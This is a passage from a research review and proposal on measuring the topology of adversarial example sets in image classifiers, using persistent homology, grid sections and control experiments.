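Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, come closest to this kind of analysis. They attacked a MobileNetV2 image classifier with the fast gradient sign method and two iterated attacks, then computed the persistent homology of both the adversarial images and the network's activations. As they raised the perturbation budget and the classifier made more errors, the average lifetimes of components and loops in pixel space fell, and the estimated dimension of the set of adversarial images rose. They concluded that successful attacks simplify the topology of what they call the adversarial manifold.

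The average lifetime of components can't support that conclusion by itself. Any set of n distinct points has n − 1 component bars that end, whatever its shape. Magai and Ayzenberg note that the total length of these bars equals the length of the shortest tree of straight lines joining all the points. A lower average means that neighbouring images are closer together, not that there are fewer pieces.

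Each clean image also contributed one adversarial version, so most of the barcode reflects the spacing of the original images. Independent noise would have pushed the images farther apart on average, so the fall must have another cause, such as perturbations that move different images towards one another, or clipping of the pixel values. Adding random noise of the same size to the clean images, with the same clipping, would help distinguish these causes. No published study seems to have counted the pieces or holes in the adversarial set of a single image.

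### Biased samples and nearly equal distances

Attacks do not sample the adversarial set evenly. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) notes that strong attacks such as projected gradient descent nearly always use the whole perturbation budget, so their results lie on the surface of the ball of allowed perturbations. They would find no points in a misclassified pocket that lies entirely inside the ball. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary have the opposite bias, toward points nearer the original input. Either kind of attack may also leave large parts of the set unsampled because of the paths its gradient steps take, and these gaps could make a connected region look like separate pieces.

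Even an unbiased search could not cover the set. Halving each side of a cube produces 2^25, or about 34 million, smaller cubes in 25 dimensions, the dimension Tramèr and colleagues reported for their transferable adversarial examples, and about 10^925 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. One sample per smaller cube would still give a very coarse picture, with only two points along each side.

Distances also carry less information in high dimensions. If we draw 1,000 random points from a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, the closest two are typically about 1.35ε apart and the farthest two about 1.47ε. As balls grow around these points, nearly all changes in the topology of their union happen within a narrow range of radii.

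Whether this hides separate pieces depends on how far apart the pieces are. In the earlier slab example, the two caps lie on opposite sides of a clean image. The table gives the typical distance between random points of the caps, and individual distances vary by only about 0.01ε.

| Distance from the image to each boundary | Two points in the same cap | Two points in opposite caps |
|---|---|---|
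| 0.5ε | 1.22ε | 1.58ε |
| 0.1ε | 1.41ε | 1.42ε |

In the first case, growing balls would join the points of each cap long before they joined the caps, and one component bar would be clearly longer than the rest. In the second, 1,000 points would show no clear gap, although the two caps are just as separate. Random points in the caps are also hard to obtain, because the caps fill almost none of the ball. The staged sampling of Webb and colleagues might reach them, but it could miss one cap if all the samples kept at some stage lay on the other cap's side.

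Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, show the same problem on a circle, which has a known hole. They sampled points from a circle of radius 1 in 50-dimensional space and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise alone puts two points about 2.5 apart, which is more than the circle's diameter of 2, and persistent homology could not distinguish the circle's loop from spurious ones. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves that barcodes become unreliable when samples are few and the noise is high-dimensional.

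Damrich and colleagues recovered the loop by replacing straight-line distance with a distance based on random walks between near neighbours. The 2024 paper instead reduces the number of dimensions first, but Damrich and colleagues object that this requires knowing the true dimension of the data. Both methods are designed for a low-dimensional shape blurred by noise. An adversarial set has the full dimension of input space, so it has no lower-dimensional shape for these methods to recover.

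### How many samples are enough

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, proved how many points suffice under good conditions. Let M be a smooth, closed surface of dimension k, and let τ be the largest radius to which a tube around M can grow before it runs into itself. For a sphere, τ is the radius. Draw n points uniformly from M and put a ball of radius r around each, where r is less than τ/2. With probability above 1 − q, the union of the balls has the same homology as M, including the number of components, loops and cavities, if

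n > β₁ (ln β₂ + ln(1/q))

Apart from a small correction for curvature, β₁ is the k-dimensional volume of M divided by that of a k-dimensional ball of radius r/4. β₂ is the same ratio for a ball of radius r/8.

For a circle of radius 1, with r just under 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, about 175 points are enough. For a 25-dimensional sphere of the same radius, the theorem requires about 4 × 10^25. Fewer points may work in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not the smallest, but the requirement grows exponentially with k.

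Adversarial sets also violate the theorem's assumptions. Attacks don't sample uniformly, and the decision boundary of a ReLU network has creases, where τ is zero. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) extends the theorem to several kinds of noisy sample, but noise around a surface is a different problem from an attack that produces no samples on part of the surface.

### Counting pieces as the budget grows

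Low-dimensional sections avoid most of these sampling problems, because we can label every point on a fine grid. A three-dimensional section with 101 grid points along each axis needs about a million labels per image, which is practical for a small classifier. The section could pass through the clean image and adversarial examples from three separate attack runs, or use the nearest directions found by Paiton and colleagues.

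The budget can then take the place of the ball radius in persistent homology. The analysis would add misclassified grid points in order of their distance from the clean image. A piece is born at the smallest budget that reaches it and dies when a larger budget connects it to an older piece. The resulting barcode would show how the number of pieces depends on the budget. In the slab example, two pieces would appear once the budget reached the boundaries, and they would merge only if the budget grew large enough to reach around the slab's edge.

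Since pieces may join outside the section, the next step would be to search for misclassified paths between them inside the full ball, as Kim and colleagues did. Finding such a path proves that two pieces are connected, provided the points checked along it are close enough together, but a failed search doesn't prove that they are separate. The experiment would also need many random starts, because even 300 runs leave a 5% chance of missing a piece that each run has a 1% chance of reaching.

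Small ReLU networks could provide an exact check on the section and path method. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units divides input space into at most 616,666 polyhedra, few enough for a computer to list. If there are two classes and the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, the misclassified part of each polyhedron within the budget is convex. We can then count the pieces exactly by checking which of these parts touch along a shared face. Researchers could run the method on the same network and see how often it gives the right count.

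The method should also pass tests on artificial classifiers with known answers, like the known-hole control of Swaminathan and Akgün. Within the ball, the adversarial set should be one piece if the boundary is flat and two pieces if the correctly classified points form a slab. If those points form a long beam, the adversarial set should be one piece with a loop that cannot shrink to a point. Each test should include sections at different angles, since a section along the beam can make the adversarial set look like two pieces.

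The number of pieces also depends on whether a piece is defined by a single wrong class or by misclassification in general. Bell and colleagues found that adding noise to an adversarial image often gives it a third label, neither the original class nor the attack's target. Points assigned to one wrong class could therefore form separate pieces even if the set of all misclassified points is connected, so an experiment should report both counts.

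### Do the sets of neighbouring images join?

The adversarial sets of two photographs can usually join only through the adversarial sets of the images between them, so a test needs a continuous series of natural images. A program that draws rotated letters, like the one Stutz and colleagues used, can produce such a series.

The search starts with an adversarial version of the first letter, x₀ + δ. At each step, it rotates the letter slightly, keeps the perturbation δ, and checks whether the new picture is still misclassified. If it isn't, the search looks for a small change to δ that restores a wrong label without exceeding the budget. The label must also stay wrong on the way from the old picture to the new one, or the search may have jumped to another piece of the adversarial set. If this works all the way to the last letter, x₁, at least one piece of its adversarial set is connected to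 a piece of the first letter's set.

A universal perturbation would simplify the test. If one perturbation v fools the classifier on every letter in the series, the images x + v form a continuous misclassified path. Existing results do not show that such perturbations work on every image along a continuous path.

A suitable control is a classifier built to be vulnerable at only two separate stretches of the rotation and to classify every point correctly in the balls around the letters between them. The search should fail between the two stretches. On an ordinary network, the experimenter should also repeat the search from several starting perturbations, because some pieces may continue along the series while others end.

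### Around the manifold or on one side

A simple first test is to reverse each adversarial perturbation δ and check whether −δ also causes an error. With a single flat boundary, δ and −δ can't both cause errors. If the adversarial set surrounds the image in many directions, both should often cause errors at the same budget. Two caps on opposite sides of the image would give the same result, so the next step is to examine the directions between them.

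A topological analysis is easiest where the data manifold is known. If the manifold has codimension 2, the perpendicular directions at each point form a circle, which we can test at small intervals all the way around. Errors would form a ring around the point if they occurred in every direction, and would lie to one side if they occurred only on one arc. In higher codimension, two- and three-dimensional sections of the perpendicular space can show rings and shells, but errors in the remaining dimensions may fill the holes these enclose.

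For photographs, the answer also depends on an approximation of the manifold, so the experiment should compare results from several generators or local subspaces. Random subspaces of the same dimension would show what to expect if the manifold played no role. Pixel limits also need a control, because they removed many directions from Paiton and colleagues' measurements. One option is to compress the images' contrast so that all pixel values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, retrain the classifier, and allow changes of at most 0.1 per pixel.

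The same sections could test Bell and colleagues' conjecture that adversarial examples lie inside cones or other sharply curved parts of the wrong class's region. A cone's width grows in proportion to the distance from its tip, while the region beyond a flat boundary has no such limit on its width. Measuring the width at several depths past the boundary would distinguish these shapes, as long as the sections include directions in which the region is narrow.

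### What stays the same across attacks and networks

The adversarial set depends on the network, the clean image and the budget, but not on the attack. If samples from two attacks give different barcodes for the same set, at least one attack has sampled it poorly. Sampling on a grid avoids this problem within a section, but the choice of section still depends on an attack. Researchers should repeat the analysis with sections chosen by different attacks and count a feature as established only if it appears in more than one of those sections.

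To compare networks, researchers could use the same images and sections for all of them. A section chosen by attacking one network will pass through that network's errors but may miss another's, so some sections should be chosen by attacking each network. Training several copies of one design from different random starting weights would show how much barcodes vary by chance. Differences between designs would be meaningful only if they were larger than this variation.

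Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images, so its effect on topology should be tested with two comparisons. At a fixed perturbation budget, the adversarial set might lose pieces only because the budget no longer reaches them. The same networks should therefore also be compared at equal multiples of each image's distance to the boundary. If the barcodes match in this second comparison, training has changed the scale of the adversarial set but not its topology in the sections tested.
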